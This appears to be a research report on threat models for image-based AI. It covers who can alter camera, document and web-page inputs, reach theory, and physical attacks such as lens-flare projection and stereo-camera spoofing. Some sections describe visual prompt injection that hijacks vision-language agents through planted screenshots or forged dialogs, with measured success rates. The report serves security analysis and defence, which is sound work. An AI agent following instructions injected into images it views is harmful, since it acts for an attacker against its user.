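# Threat models for AI that takes images: who can alter which input, and how far their reach extends

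## What an image-reading system takes in, and what a threat model asks

Many AI systems work from images. Driving software finds lanes and signs in camera images, identity services compare a face with the photograph on a licence, accounts departments use models to read invoices, and some assistants operate a computer by looking at its screen. People other than the system's owner can usually change some of what appears in these images. Researchers in adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, have spent about two decades investigating what such people can achieve. Their basic tool is the threat model, a description of what an attacker wants, knows and can change.

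The first step in writing a threat model for images is to trace how an image reaches the model, because different people have access at different points along the way.

### From scene to decision

A car approaching a stop sign sees it through a camera. *SoK* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks on vehicle cameras, divides the path from the sign to the car's software into four layers: the physical world, the sensor, data preparation and the application.

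Light from the sun, street lamps and headlights falls on the sign, which reflects some of it towards the car. Shadow or rain can alter the light on the way. A lens focuses it on a sensor, a grid of thousands or millions of light-sensitive elements. These elements measure brightness but not colour, so a mosaic of tiny filters covers them, most often in blocks of four with one red, one blue and two green. Many sensors read the grid line by line, so a carefully timed light can leave stripes across the picture. The camera then turns the readings into numbers and sends them down a cable as a stream of data called the feed.

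At the other end of the cable, an image signal processor turns the raw mosaic into an ordinary colour picture. It may also remove noise, correct the colours, crop the picture, shrink it to the size the model needs and compress it into a file, losing some detail. The model then receives the processed picture, and if the model outputs "stop sign", other software triggers braking. Many systems also use the picture to set the exposure for later ones, which creates a feedback loop.

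Researchers have found attacks at all four layers. Of the 38 attacks in Kühr and colleagues' risk table, 32 start in the physical world, one targets the link between camera and processor, and five start in software. Some of the physical attacks exploit weaknesses in the sensor or the software behind it, so even someone who can only stand in front of the camera can evidently exploit those weaknesses. The counts reflect what researchers chose to study, so they don't show how often these attacks happen.

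The processing also differs from one camera to the next. *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021) showed this experimentally with attacks that target individual camera types through slight differences in how each acquires and processes an image. Two cars with different cameras therefore receive different inputs from the same sign in the same light.

### Two routes without a camera

The sender of a document supplies the image directly, or a file that software turns into one, so there is no camera and weather and distance have no effect. *Multimodal-SEA* (2026), a set of tests for AI assistants facing con artists, gives examples of what an outsider can send. A simulated attacker writes to a person whose assistant reads the messages. The attacker can attach an image, a short video, or a document such as a contract, invoice or statement, and can also supply a website.

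The web page is the other route. It matters mostly for agents, systems that let a model act, for example by clicking, sending messages or calling software tools. The model inside is often a vision-language model, which takes images and text together and answers in text or actions. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHijack*, describe the cycle in three steps:

y = M(I ⊕ δ, b, h), a = P(y), E′ = T(E, a)

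The model M receives a screenshot I, the user's task b and a short history h, and writes an output y. A parser P, a program that picks commands out of text, turns y into an action a, such as a keystroke. The computer carries out the action, moving from state E to state E′, and the agent captures the next screenshot. The attacker controls only δ, an image in one fixed region of the page. In the paper's example, a user asks for help installing a piece of software, and the agent opens a technical page where one picture is controlled by someone with no direct access to the user's computer.

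### Five channels, and who has a hand in them

Sorting these routes by where the image content gets in gives five channels.

- Lighting depends on the weather and on whoever runs the lamps, such as a building manager or a city's street-lighting department. Anyone nearby with a torch, a projector or a laser can add to it.
- The camera and its feed are in the hands of the manufacturer, the installer, the maintenance firm and whoever runs the network. When an identity check uses the customer's own phone, the customer has this channel too.
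- The object in view may belong to a road authority or an advertiser, and a passer-by can put a sticker on it. At a face check it is the person being checked.
- Arriving documents come from customers, suppliers, job applicants and anyone else who has the address.
- A web page has an owner, but advertisers, sellers who upload product photographs and people who post comments often fill parts of it.

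Most of these people mean no harm, but they count as actors because an actor is anyone who can change an input. A caretaker, for example, changes an input by swapping a lamp.

Some cases are close to the border between channels. Holding a photograph of someone else's face up to the lens uses the object channel. Replacing the camera's output with a recorded video uses the feed and is called feed replacement. Identity-check standards call this an injection attack, an unfortunate name because it is unrelated to the prompt injection described below.

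### Goal, knowledge and capability

*Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) and *The Attack Generator* (Assion, Schlicht and colleagues, 2019) both build a threat model from the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

An attack is targeted if it aims for a particular wrong answer, such as reading a stop sign as a speed-limit sign, and untargeted if any wrong answer will do. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts attackers' goals more broadly into causing wrong outputs, stopping the system from working, obtaining private information and, with generative models, getting around the owner's restrictions on use.

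Attackers usually cause wrong outputs with an adversarial example, an input designed to make a model err. If a model labels an image correctly and an attacker alters the image so that the model labels it wrongly, the altered image is an adversarial example. Many papers also require it to look almost the same as the original. The broader definition, without that requirement, is more useful for threat models, since an attacker with a sticker may have no reason to make it faint. A patch is a visible pattern confined to one region of an image or object.

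Threat models differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker knows its internals, as anyone who has downloaded an openly published model does, while a black-box attacker does not. Assion and colleagues further divide black-box attackers into those who see the model's probabilities, those who see only its final label, those who get a limited number of queries, and those who see no output at all. Even the last group can use transfer, which means building the attack on one model and using it on another that they cannot inspect.

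Earlier attacks on neural networks had assumed that the attacker could give the model exact pixel values. In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) changed each pixel value in their images by at most 16 on the 0–255 scale, printed the images on an office printer, photographed the prints with a phone and gave the photographs to a classifier. With randomly chosen images and their simplest method, the classifier got 79.8% of the untouched prints right and 36.4% of the altered ones. The attack was white-box, and the photographs were taken in normal indoor light with the camera pointed roughly straight at the page. A phone app running a different model also misclassified altered prints, which showed that the attack could transfer, but the paper gives no success rate for this test.

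They also varied the image the attacker starts from. When they kept only images on which the attack had already worked in digital form, accuracy on the altered prints fell to 5.1% with the simple method. With a finer, step-by-step method, the same selection raised accuracy from 49.0% to 60.0%. They attribute this rise to very finely tuned changes often failing to survive printing and photography. Being free to choose the starting image therefore helps an attacker, but printing and photography can cancel that advantage.

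An attacker's capability is what they can change. In *MMA-SafetyBench* (2026), a set of safety tests for agents, the attacker can insert forged alerts, dialog boxes, document stamps or video overlays into what the agent sees, but cannot alter the user's instruction, the agent's tools or its permissions. The benchmark tests visual prompt injection, which is content placed in an image so that a vision-language model follows it instead of its user. Vassilev and colleagues trace prompt injection to applications that give the model instructions and data together, so that something that arrives as data can work as a command. The damage can spread in an agent because, as *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) points out, an instruction that the agent wrongly trusts can shape its plans, its use of tools and what it stores in memory.

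An attack labelled "black-box" may still depend on knowledge that a real attacker would lack. The attacker in *MMA-SafetyBench* is black-box in that they have no access to the model's weights. But the people who built the tests could see the steps of the agent's normal task and the current state of its screen, and they used both to decide where to put the forgery. A stranger who posts a picture on a website would know neither. Serban and colleagues warn more generally that a threat model describes a hypothetical attacker, who may bear no relation to real ones.

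### Three questions and an empty table

One can relate the hypothetical attacker to real people by asking three questions about each channel: who can alter it, what range of inputs they can produce, and how often and against how many systems they can do so.

An actor's reach is the range of changes they can make to the input, from adding a small mark to an object to controlling the whole image. Published figures often leave this reach unclear. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which changes to under 5% of a web page's pixels succeeded 67% of the time against agents that browse by sight. The percentage doesn't show whether those pixels made up one product photograph, which a seller controls, or were scattered across the page, where only the site's owner could alter them.

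The number of attempts an attacker gets matters just as much. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to fool a classifier. Someone with an account on an online service may be able to send that many in an afternoon. A person standing at a passport gate gets perhaps three tries, so the same method is useless there unless they can prepare the attack on another model and rely on it transferring to the gate's. An attacker who puts a picture on a popular web page can reach every agent that visits with a single upload.

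The answers fit in a table with one row for each pairing of an actor and a channel.

| Actor | Channel | Reach | Attempts | Knowledge | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| | Lighting | | | | |
| | Camera and feed | | | | |
| | Object in view | | | | |
| | Arriving document | | | | |
| | Web page | | | | |

"Attempts" covers both the number of tries and the number of systems exposed. The last column is included because every driver can see a sticker on a stop sign, but a forged notice on a page that only an agent opens may go unseen by people.

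Kühr and colleagues use similar headings. Following ISO 21434, a security standard for the car industry, they rate the feasibility of each attack by the knowledge, equipment, distance and expertise it takes. But they rate attacks rather than the people listed in the table, and the same attack can be easier for one person than for another. The attack on the link between camera and processor gets their lowest risk score, partly because the attacker has to be within ten centimetres. That seems fair for a stranger on the pavement, but a garage mechanic may have the car all day, so the distance is no obstacle.

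### Why the kinds of evidence stay apart

Filling in the table takes several kinds of evidence, suited to different questions. A theorem covers every attacker who fits its definitions, but it does not establish that anyone has the access it assumes. For example, Vassilev and colleagues cite Tramèr's result that detecting adversarial examples is equivalent to classifying them robustly, which is itself a hard problem.

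A successful laboratory attack shows that the attack can work with the access the researchers allowed themselves. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the outcome the attacker wanted, so it depends heavily on which outcome is counted. Liu and colleagues measured three outcomes in an experiment with 600 online cases. The model produced the attacker's target text at a rate of 84.5%, the parser accepted the output as the intended action in 47.0% of cases, and the intended change to the computer took place in 20.3%. The researchers had trained each patch on the model it was meant to fool and placed it at a fixed position on pages they controlled. *MMA-SafetyBench* counts success by where the agent tries to click or what it writes, without checking for any effect on the computer, so its rates should be compared with the first two figures, not with the 20.3%.

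Tests of products on sale use the access that a customer or stranger really has, rather than the access assumed in laboratory studies. Surveys of organisations can show how many outsiders have that access. Case reports establish that someone has carried out an attack, and they can reveal methods that theorems and laboratory success rates would not have predicted. US federal prosecutors described a New Jersey man who got fake driving licences past the identity service ID.me as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud. Vassilev and colleagues report that he did it by wearing wigs. Such cases reach prosecutors only if somebody notices the fraud.

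## Theory: how to define the range of inputs an attacker can produce

Each entry in the table's reach column must be exact enough that two readers would interpret it the same way. "Can put a sticker on a stop sign" doesn't specify how big the sticker may be, whether drivers must still recognise the sign, or whether the attacker can choose which sign. By 2018, well over fifty papers on defending classifiers had settled such questions with the same rule, that the attacker receives an image and may change its pixels only slightly. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued that this rule matched no real security threat they could find, and proposed five classes of reach to choose from instead.

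### Five classes and their examples

Each class combines a rule about the starting point with a rule about the finished input.

| Class | Starting point | Limit on the finished input |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | The attacker takes what comes | A person cannot tell it from the original |
| Content-preserving perturbation | The attacker takes what comes | It still shows the same thing, such as the same person |
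| Non-suspicious input | The attacker chooses | It looks to a person like a real input |
| Content-constrained input | The attacker chooses | It carries some required content, such as a cat, but any cat will do |
| Unconstrained input | The attacker chooses | None |

A pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get it past software that compares streams with the original. The pirate has to start from that match because it is the one the audience wants. Pirates crop the picture, add a large border or film a television screen. Viewers tolerate these visible changes, so the perturbation only has to preserve the content. Someone who posts a compromising picture to harass a particular person must also start from specific content and preserve it, although the people who see the picture are bystanders rather than accomplices.

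The example for non-suspicious inputs is a group whose faces are on a blacklist at a restricted site and who want to get any one member inside. Guards at the entrance don't know the banned faces, but they check that every visitor's face is visible and watch for odd behaviour. The group can disguise any member in any way that passes for an ordinary face. If the site removes its guards, the group can use any input at all. The "who would notice" column of the table therefore helps determine the reach column.

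Image spam is content-constrained because the advertisement has to be readable, but the spammer can draw the whole image from scratch without staying close to an original. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition is unconstrained, since nobody is watching and the thief can hold anything up to the camera.

Even the thief has to build a physical object, and the phone in this example checks a depth map as well as a picture. Gilmer and colleagues treat such practical limits separately from the five classes. "Unconstrained" therefore means that the attacker's input doesn't have to look a particular way, and a thief who can make masks can still produce a wider range of inputs than one who can't.

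### Which classes contain which

For a given starting image, every indistinguishable change also preserves the content, so indistinguishable perturbations are a subset of content-preserving ones. Content-preserving perturbations are a subset of content-constrained inputs if the starting image has the required content. For example, if the input must show a cat, an altered picture of one particular cat still qualifies as long as that cat is recognisable. The unconstrained class contains all possible inputs, including those in the other three classes.

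Non-suspicious inputs don't fit into this chain. An input can preserve its content and still look suspicious, as when a boxing match filmed off a television looks like a pirated copy. It can also look real without carrying the required content, like a holiday photograph with no advertisement in it. So a defence that copes with every content-preserving change may still fail against a non-suspicious input, and vice versa. An indistinguishable change leaves an image non-suspicious only if the image looked ordinary to begin with.

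Where one class does contain another, we can use the order to check published results. An attacker with more freedom can always copy one with less, so a defence should never score better against the freer attacker. Gilmer and colleagues call such a result hardness inversion. The likely explanation is that the researchers' search missed attacks available to the freer attacker.

### Reach as a set

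Some notation makes these comparisons exact. This report uses its own, which has a close precedent in *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* (2019). That paper defines a threat model as a function from a set of images to the set of images an attacker can make from them.

Write R_A(x) for the set of model inputs that actor A can bring about from starting point x, and H for the set of inputs that lead the system to the harmful decision in the situation at hand. Harm is possible when the two sets overlap:

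R_A(x) ∩ H ≠ ∅

Whether an input belongs in H, the set of harmful inputs, depends on the situation. Suppose someone covers a stop sign with a picture of a speed-limit sign. The car's model reads the picture correctly, but the car drives through the junction, so the input belongs in H. On an open road, the same picture would be harmless. A definition based on the model's errors would miss the attack at the junction.

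Who chooses the starting point x determines how many overlaps the attacker needs. If chance supplies x, the attacker can do harm only in the share of cases where R_A(x) overlaps H. If A can choose x from a set S, A's total reach is the union of R_A(x) over every x in S, and one x for which R_A(x) overlaps H is enough. For example, the blacklisted group can send whichever member the software recognises least reliably. Similarly, a spammer can get some advertisement through a filter more easily than a particular message. Kurakin and colleagues found the same advantage with printed photographs, though only with the simpler of the two methods.

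Two actors together can reach at least what each can reach alone:

R_{A+B}(x) ⊇ R_A(x) ∪ R_B(x)

Two attackers who can change the same input can together produce every input that either could produce alone, provided each can also leave it unchanged. Often they can produce more. *Functional Adversarial Attacks* (2019) combines adding a separate small amount to each pixel with applying one function to all pixels, for example to shift every shade of a colour in the same way. The combination yields images that neither kind of change could produce by itself. As a simpler example, a camera might misread a badge once its image is 50 levels darker on the 0–255 scale. A caretaker can darken the image by up to 30 levels by dimming the lamp, and a visitor can darken it by another 30 by shading the badge. Together they can darken it by 60 levels, which is enough to cause the error even if the caretaker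 doesn't know about the visitor.

### The small-perturbation rule

The rule in those fifty-odd papers gives the attacker an image x with correct label y and asks for the most damaging small change δ:

δ* = argmax L(x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε

L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The norm ‖δ‖_p measures the size of the change and ε limits it, so R(x) is a ball of radius ε around x. *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) lists three norms in common use. L0 counts the altered pixels, L2 is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, and L∞ is the largest change to any single value. A typical limit for small colour photographs is an L∞ of 8 on the 0–255 scale, which lets the attacker alter every pixel but change no value by more than 8.

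An attacker with access to the model's internals usually searches this ball with projected gradient descent. The attacker computes how a slight change to each pixel would affect the loss (the gradient), takes a step in the direction that raises the loss, trims any change that exceeds ε, and repeats. Researchers then report how often the model errs on the altered test images.

Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, points out that that figure is only partly a worst case. The attacker picks the worst change, but the starting image is random, so the result is an average over starting images. It is also hard to measure, because finding the worst change is computationally intractable in general, and a search that misses it makes the defence look stronger than it is. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposed defences that later attacks showed to be weaker than reported.

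The rule is convenient because each altered image can keep the original's label. A small enough change to a photograph of a cat still leaves a photograph of a cat, so nobody has to check thousands of altered images. But the norms are a poor match for what people notice. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is barely visible, yet for most photographs it is a large change in any of these norms. Of two images at the same L2 distance from an original, one can look almost identical to it and the other badly damaged.

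The same paper shows how much of what an attacker can produce a small ball can leave out. Madry and colleagues had built a defence for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, to withstand changes of up to 0.3 to each pixel on a 0–1 scale. Many attempts to break it within that limit had failed. Gilmer and colleagues instead required only that the digit stay readable. They marked every pixel within two steps of a bright stroke as foreground and altered only the background, and the defence's accuracy fell to 0%. They also drew a line at a random angle across the image, which takes no knowledge of the model or its training data. The median number of queries before the model made a mistake was six.

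They call the background result unsurprising, since nobody had designed the defence for such changes. A larger ε would not fix the problem, because a ball big enough to include the altered backgrounds would also include pictures of other digits, and then the free labels would be wrong. Handwritten digits are an easy case, because software can separate the strokes from the background. The exercise stands in for the harassing photograph and does not test any real content filter.

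### The knocked-over stop sign

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product, service or system whose attackers would have to make changed images indistinguishable from the originals, and found none. Attackers often benefit from subtlety, because it lets them deny an attack or continue it for longer. But if a subtle change fails, they can make a more obvious one or start from another image.

The usual motivating example was a stop sign altered slightly so that self-driving cars drive through the junction. Making such a sign takes effort and expertise, and the sign may not fool the model the car actually uses. An attacker could instead cover the sign with a picture of another, put a bag over it or knock it down. Knocking it down requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Wind also blows signs down, so designers of self-driving cars must handle missing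 signs anyway, as well as pedestrians wearing T-shirts with road signs printed on them.

The same comparison weakens other attack scenarios. A driver who wants to avoid tickets could design an adversarial number plate, but a person may review the photograph. A clear spray sold to overexpose plates in photographs would defeat the human reviewer too. A fraudster could alter a cheque so that a machine reads a larger sum, but a bank teller who later compares the image with the transaction would see the mismatch, so ordinary forgery might go undetected for longer.

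These are admittedly sketches, with no measurements of cost. They show that an attacker with a cheap, crude option has little reason to choose a subtle one. They don't show that subtle attacks fail, and for road signs, tests on real vehicles are the way to settle that. Serban and colleagues reach a related conclusion. They argue that software cannot distinguish a small change from a large one, so both have the same impact on security. The size of a change therefore matters only where a person might look at the input.

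A more recent scenario comes closer to needing imperceptible changes. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026), the attacker makes tiny changes to harmless images and posts them publicly. Other people use the images in requests to an AI service, and a guard model that screens for unsafe content wrongly blocks those requests. The attacker has no control over the text that users write but needs white-box access to the guard, which is realistic when its developer has published it. The paper requires the changes to be imperceptible and enforces this with an L∞ limit. But these users never see the original image, so they can't compare it with the altered one. The altered image has to look normal and be worth using, which makes it a non-suspicious input, and the attacker also chooses which image to start from.

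### Why researchers kept the rule

Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the 2018 paper that criticizes the norm limit, had introduced the limit with two colleagues as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate. They hoped that solutions would carry over to harder problems, but the paper reports that the solutions had not. In a note under his own name, Goodfellow still defends research on small changes as basic science that may later matter for security.

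Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), again including Goodfellow, go further in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, arguing that a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too. They therefore treat robustness to small changes as a minimum requirement, though they concede that the rule is highly limited and does not match real threats. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, likewise call this robustness necessary but not sufficient, and add that the problem remains largely unsolved after a decade of work.

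Whether the requirement is a minimum depends on the attacker. Someone who sends an image file can set every pixel, so they can produce any image in the ball, and a model that fails on any of those images is vulnerable to them. Someone with a sticker can make large changes to part of a sign but can't adjust each pixel in the picture by a small, chosen amount. They can produce only some of the images in the ball, along with others outside it. A model could therefore fail the small-change test and still be safe from this person, or pass the test and still be fooled by the sticker.

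The strongest argument for a rule limiting the attacker's inputs is that attacks and defences are hard to evaluate without one. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) notes that an attacker with no limits can typically get past any defence, so a test against one reveals little. *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019) warns that without a norm bound, researchers can't compare attacks fairly, and it is unclear what a proof of safety would mean.

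*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest that would use human judges instead of a norm to decide which images an attacker may use. Defenders would submit models that answer "bird" or "bicycle" or abstain. Attackers, with full access to the models, could submit any image that the judges unanimously agreed was clearly one or the other. A single confident mistake would break a model, and the first to survive 90 days would win the main prize. To stop models from abstaining on everything, each would have to answer correctly on at least 80% of a set of ordinary images. Because people must look at every attack, the proposed rules allow each team only ten a day.

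The range of inputs is harder to define for prompt injection. Rando and colleagues explain that the norm made sense for classifiers because replacing a picture of a cat with one of a dog is not an interesting attack, so the altered image had to stay near the original. In prompt injection, the attacker wants an unauthorised action, which is just as harmful whatever the input looks like, and there is no natural original to measure from. An image that carries an injected instruction is a non-suspicious input if the user can see the screen, and close to unconstrained if only an agent opens the page.

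### What a guarantee covers

Certified defences aim to end the cycle in which new attacks keep breaking defences. For a given input, they compute a radius and prove that no change within it can alter the model's answer. This guarantee covers both known and future attacks, as long as their changes stay within the radius.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that users are likely to read too much into a certificate. It shows that the model's answer is stable, not that it is correct. A model that gives the same answer to every image would earn a certificate for every image. An input that an attacker has already altered can also have a certificate, which then guarantees that the wrong answer is stable.

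The choice of norm also matters. Cullen and colleagues show how much a certificate in one norm covers in another. For example, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, each on a 0–1 scale. A certificate with an L2 radius of 1 covers changing any single value from fully dark to fully bright. But if the attacker changes every value by the same amount, the certificate only covers changes of up to 1/√150,528, or about 0.0026, which is less than one level on the 0–255 scale. It is unlikely to cover rotating or shifting the image.

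Cullen and colleagues also accept the objection that a partial guarantee is still better than none, but they expect the word "guarantee" to make users drop other precautions. They offer no measurements to support this prediction about users' behaviour. A threat map can address the problem by recording the certified set next to the actor's reach and showing how much of that reach the set covers.

Researchers still use norm limits by default. *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* (2026), a theoretical paper on models that turn images and instructions into robot actions, calls L∞-limited attacks the field's standard threat model and a conservative baseline for safety. This baseline is conservative only if the real attacker can do no more than the limit allows. The paper's main theorem also covers changes produced by any fixed generator of altered images, as long as the attack works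 only through the image the model receives.

### Describing reach from the attacker's side

A definition can also begin with what a person is able to do. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, developed one for malicious software, where an attacker must change a working program and cannot simply edit the numbers that a classifier computes from it. They require any such attack to state four things, which apply readily to a sticker on a stop sign:

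- the available transformations, such as adding stickers but not repainting the sign;
- the semantics to preserve, if the attacker needs drivers to go on reading it as a stop sign;
- plausibility, meaning that a person who inspects the sign takes the stickers for ordinary graffiti;
- robustness to preprocessing, so that the pattern still works after the camera's software has shrunk and compressed the picture.

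Let z be the real object, T a sequence of changes to it and φ the process that turns the object into model input. The attacker's reach is every φ(T(z)) for which T meets all four conditions. An attacker who supplies a digital image can normally write the pixels directly, without having to find a change to a real object that produces them. That search is necessary when the input comes from a camera, and nobody can work backwards from a desired set of pixels to a sticker that will produce exactly those pixels. A real change also has side effects, such as hiding whatever lies under the sticker.

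Pierazzi and colleagues tested their approach on about 170,000 Android apps. They generated working malicious apps that evaded a well-known classifier and a hardened version of it, taking minutes to make each one. They found that a cap on the total change to the classifier's input numbers, the counterpart of ε, was less relevant to these attacks. Because the experiment used software, it supports their method of defining the attacker's possible inputs but doesn't establish a success rate for images. The plausibility condition is the hardest to automate and often needs human judges.

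Where an actor does write pixels, a formula can record which ones. *Don't Waste the Noise* (2026) defines the permitted changes to an image with D values as

C = { δ : 0 ≤ x_i + δ_i ≤ 1, |δ_i| ≤ E_i, (1/D) Σ|δ_i| ≤ b }

Each value i has its own limit E_i, and b caps the average change, at 4/255 in the main experiments. The separate limits are also useful for much larger changes, because they specify where an attacker can alter the image, which a percentage of altered pixels does not. For a seller who controls one product photograph on a web page, E_i is 1 inside the photograph and 0 everywhere else, and there is no cap b. For the owner of the site, E_i is 1 across the page.

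The paper also distinguishes the changes an attacker can make from those the attacker's software tends to select. Its method concentrates on the pixels that most influence the model's output, but the definition of C doesn't depend on this focus. A threat map needs the same distinction, because a published attack is only one of those available to an actor, and someone else with the same access may choose another.

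### Attacks that change nothing

An attacker may not have to alter an image at all. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary images and waits for the model to get one wrong. If the model errs on a share r of such images and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one error in n tries is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If each try has a 1% chance of causing an error, the chance of at least one error in 100 tries is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. In three tries, it is about 3%. If only one error in ten leads to the decision the attacker wants, the success rate per try falls to 0.1%, and the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is about 9.5%. These figures assume that the tries are independent, so they can overstate the attacker's chances in some settings, such as when a person shows the same face to the same gate 100 times.

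Members of the public have carried out something like this attack for fun. "Not Hotdog" was a popular phone app for detecting hot dogs in photographs. Gilmer and colleagues found people on Twitter, presumably with no expertise in machine learning, who had fooled it with a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume.

Many defences against small changes raise the error rate on ordinary images, which makes this attack easier. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that researchers should assume such a defence makes the system less secure unless they can argue otherwise. More generally, they suggest that a classifier that errs on a larger volume of possible inputs can only be easier to attack.

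Goodfellow disagrees, in a subsection of the paper that presents his view separately. He argues that an error's usefulness to an attacker depends on whether it is easy to find, repeatable and common to many models. The simplest gradient attack takes a single step from each image, and the points it reaches have zero total volume, yet most undefended models fail on them. A standard test set also may not resemble the inputs a deployed system will receive. He would weight accuracy on ordinary images and accuracy under attack by how often attackers are present. In a comparison he made with two colleagues, a defended model was the better choice only if attackers using the tested method were present at least 7.1% of the time.

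Goodfellow's objection seems right about volume, but his own later work shows that ordinary errors can still do harm, because an attacker who finds one can repeat it. He considers a classifier with a 2% error rate and an attacker who may submit 10,000 images. The attacker needs 50 tries on average to find a mistake, then submits the same image for the rest, which raises the overall error rate to about 99.5%. Holding it to 5% would require an ordinary error rate of roughly one in 10,000. Random variation in the model's answers gives limited protection. If the model is more likely to be wrong than right on even one input, an attacker who keeps submitting that input succeeds more than half the time. Goodfellow suggests models that keep changing after deployment as a direction for research, not as a working defence.

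A limit on live tries, as at the passport gate, protects a system only if the attacker cannot practise elsewhere. In Goodfellow's example, intruders at a guarded building wear glasses with patterned frames so that the face check will mistake them for permitted visitors. If they can test the glasses only at the door, each failure risks arrest, so a low error rate deters them. But if the building uses commercial software, they can buy a copy and test many people and frames in private.

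## Experiments on lighting, cameras and the camera feed

The actors in this section change how the camera captures an object and leave the object itself alone. They differ mainly in how close they have to get: within sight of the lens, beside the camera, touching the lens, or connected to the cable or network behind it. As with face-recognition software, buying a copy to practise on helps, and several of the experiments assume that the attacker owns a camera of the same model as the target or has read its data sheet.

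### Projecting a pattern into the lens

*GhostImage* (Man, Li and Gerdes, 2020) uses lens flare to lay a projected picture over a stop sign in a camera's view. Without the flare, the projector would have to stand in front of the sign and would hide it. When a bright light shines into a lens, a little of it bounces between the glass elements and lands elsewhere on the sensor as a pale polygon, called a ghost. A torch makes a ghost of a single colour, but a projector can put a pattern inside it. The ghost and the light source always lie on a line through the centre of the picture, and their distances from the centre are in a fixed ratio. The attacker can use this to work out where to stand so that the ghost falls on the sign, and the projector itself can be outside the camera's view.

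Distance limits how much detail the ghost can carry. The number of projector pixels that fit inside it is

P_f = P_O S_f / [(h/w)(d/r)²]

In the formula, P_O is the projector's total number of pixels, S_f is a small area fixed by the camera's lens, h/w is the projected picture's height-to-width ratio and d is the distance. The throw ratio r is the distance divided by the picture's width, so a narrower beam has a higher ratio. Doubling the distance cuts the number of pixels to a quarter. Man and colleagues fitted an $80 camera lens to a projector and reached a throw ratio of 20, enough for a pattern of 32 by 32 pixels at one metre. The formula would allow about 8 by 8 at four metres, but their tests used coarser patterns, 4 by 4 at four metres and 2 by 2 at five.

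In the laboratory, the researchers attacked a classifier that recognised eight kinds of American traffic sign with 96% accuracy. One attacker had the same model of camera as the target but knew nothing about the classifier, and projected a shrunken picture of the sign they wanted it to report. This attacker made the classifier report a sign where there was none in 41% of attempts at one metre and 10% at five metres. Making it mistake a printed sign for a different one worked in 33% of attempts at one metre and never at five. A second attacker, with full access to the classifier, computed patterns to fool it and succeeded much more often. In both cases, the researchers cropped the camera's picture to the projected image before classifying it. A real system would first have to select that area itself, so the rates leave out one step at which the attack could fail.

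The computed patterns also had to survive the camera's automatic exposure. For this, Man and colleagues built a model of everything that happens between the projector and the finished picture:

y = γ(ρ I H δ/‖δ‖ + x), where γ = I_env / (I + I_env)

Here x is the scene as the camera would normally record it, δ is the projected colour and y is the result. I is the light the projector delivers to the lens and I_env is the light from the surroundings, both in lux. H corrects for colour shifts and ρ is a measured constant. As the projector gets brighter, the camera darkens the whole picture to compensate, so γ falls. An attacker who can only add light can therefore also darken the sign behind the ghost.

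Man and colleagues estimate that the projector should deliver about 4/3 as much light as the surroundings for the attack to work reliably. At that level γ is 3/7, so the sign has less than half its normal brightness in the picture. In noon daylight of 40,000 lux, the projector would have to deliver more than 53,000 lux to the lens.

Their outdoor test used a camera on a car's bonnet and a projector on the kerb four metres away, with patterns computed from full knowledge of the classifier. The attack failed at noon. At dusk and at night, about half of the attempts to make the classifier mistake one sign for another succeeded, and making it read a stop sign as a yield sign worked every time. They calculate that a brighter projector with a much narrower beam should work in sunshine from one metre.

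A moving car makes the attack harder, because the ghost has to cover the sign almost completely. The attacker must track the camera or accept that the pattern will appear in only occasional frames. Results also varied by camera. With a simpler lens and no adjustment of the model, attempts to create signs succeeded 75% of the time at one metre and 12.5% at four. Against a Ring indoor security camera, every attempt at one metre caused some error, but the pictures went to a publicly available classifier rather than to Ring's own software.

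This actor's reach R(x) consists of the scene x, evenly darkened, with a coarse patch of light added. Nobody normally looks at the frames in an automated car, so the altered frames don't have to look natural. The actor can still do much less than one in the unconstrained class, because they cannot choose the scene or remove anything from it.

### False obstacles for a drone

A drone that avoids obstacles needs to know how far away things are, and an attacker can give it a wrong distance with two plain lights. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *DoubleStar*, attacked stereo cameras, which have two lenses side by side. Software finds the same object in both pictures and computes its depth as

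z = f b / disparity

where f is the focal length, b is the gap between the lenses and the disparity is the difference between the object's positions in the two pictures. The attackers pointed one projector at each lens, with the beams crossing, so that a different light dominated each picture. The software then matched the two glares as if they were one object. If the projectors stand a distance d apart and z away from the camera, the false object appears at

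z_false = z · b / (b + d)

Projectors one metre apart and four metres away produce a false obstacle at 0.43 metres when the camera lenses are 12 centimetres apart. Lens flare also produced a false obstacle, because the software matched the small green ghosts in the two pictures as well.

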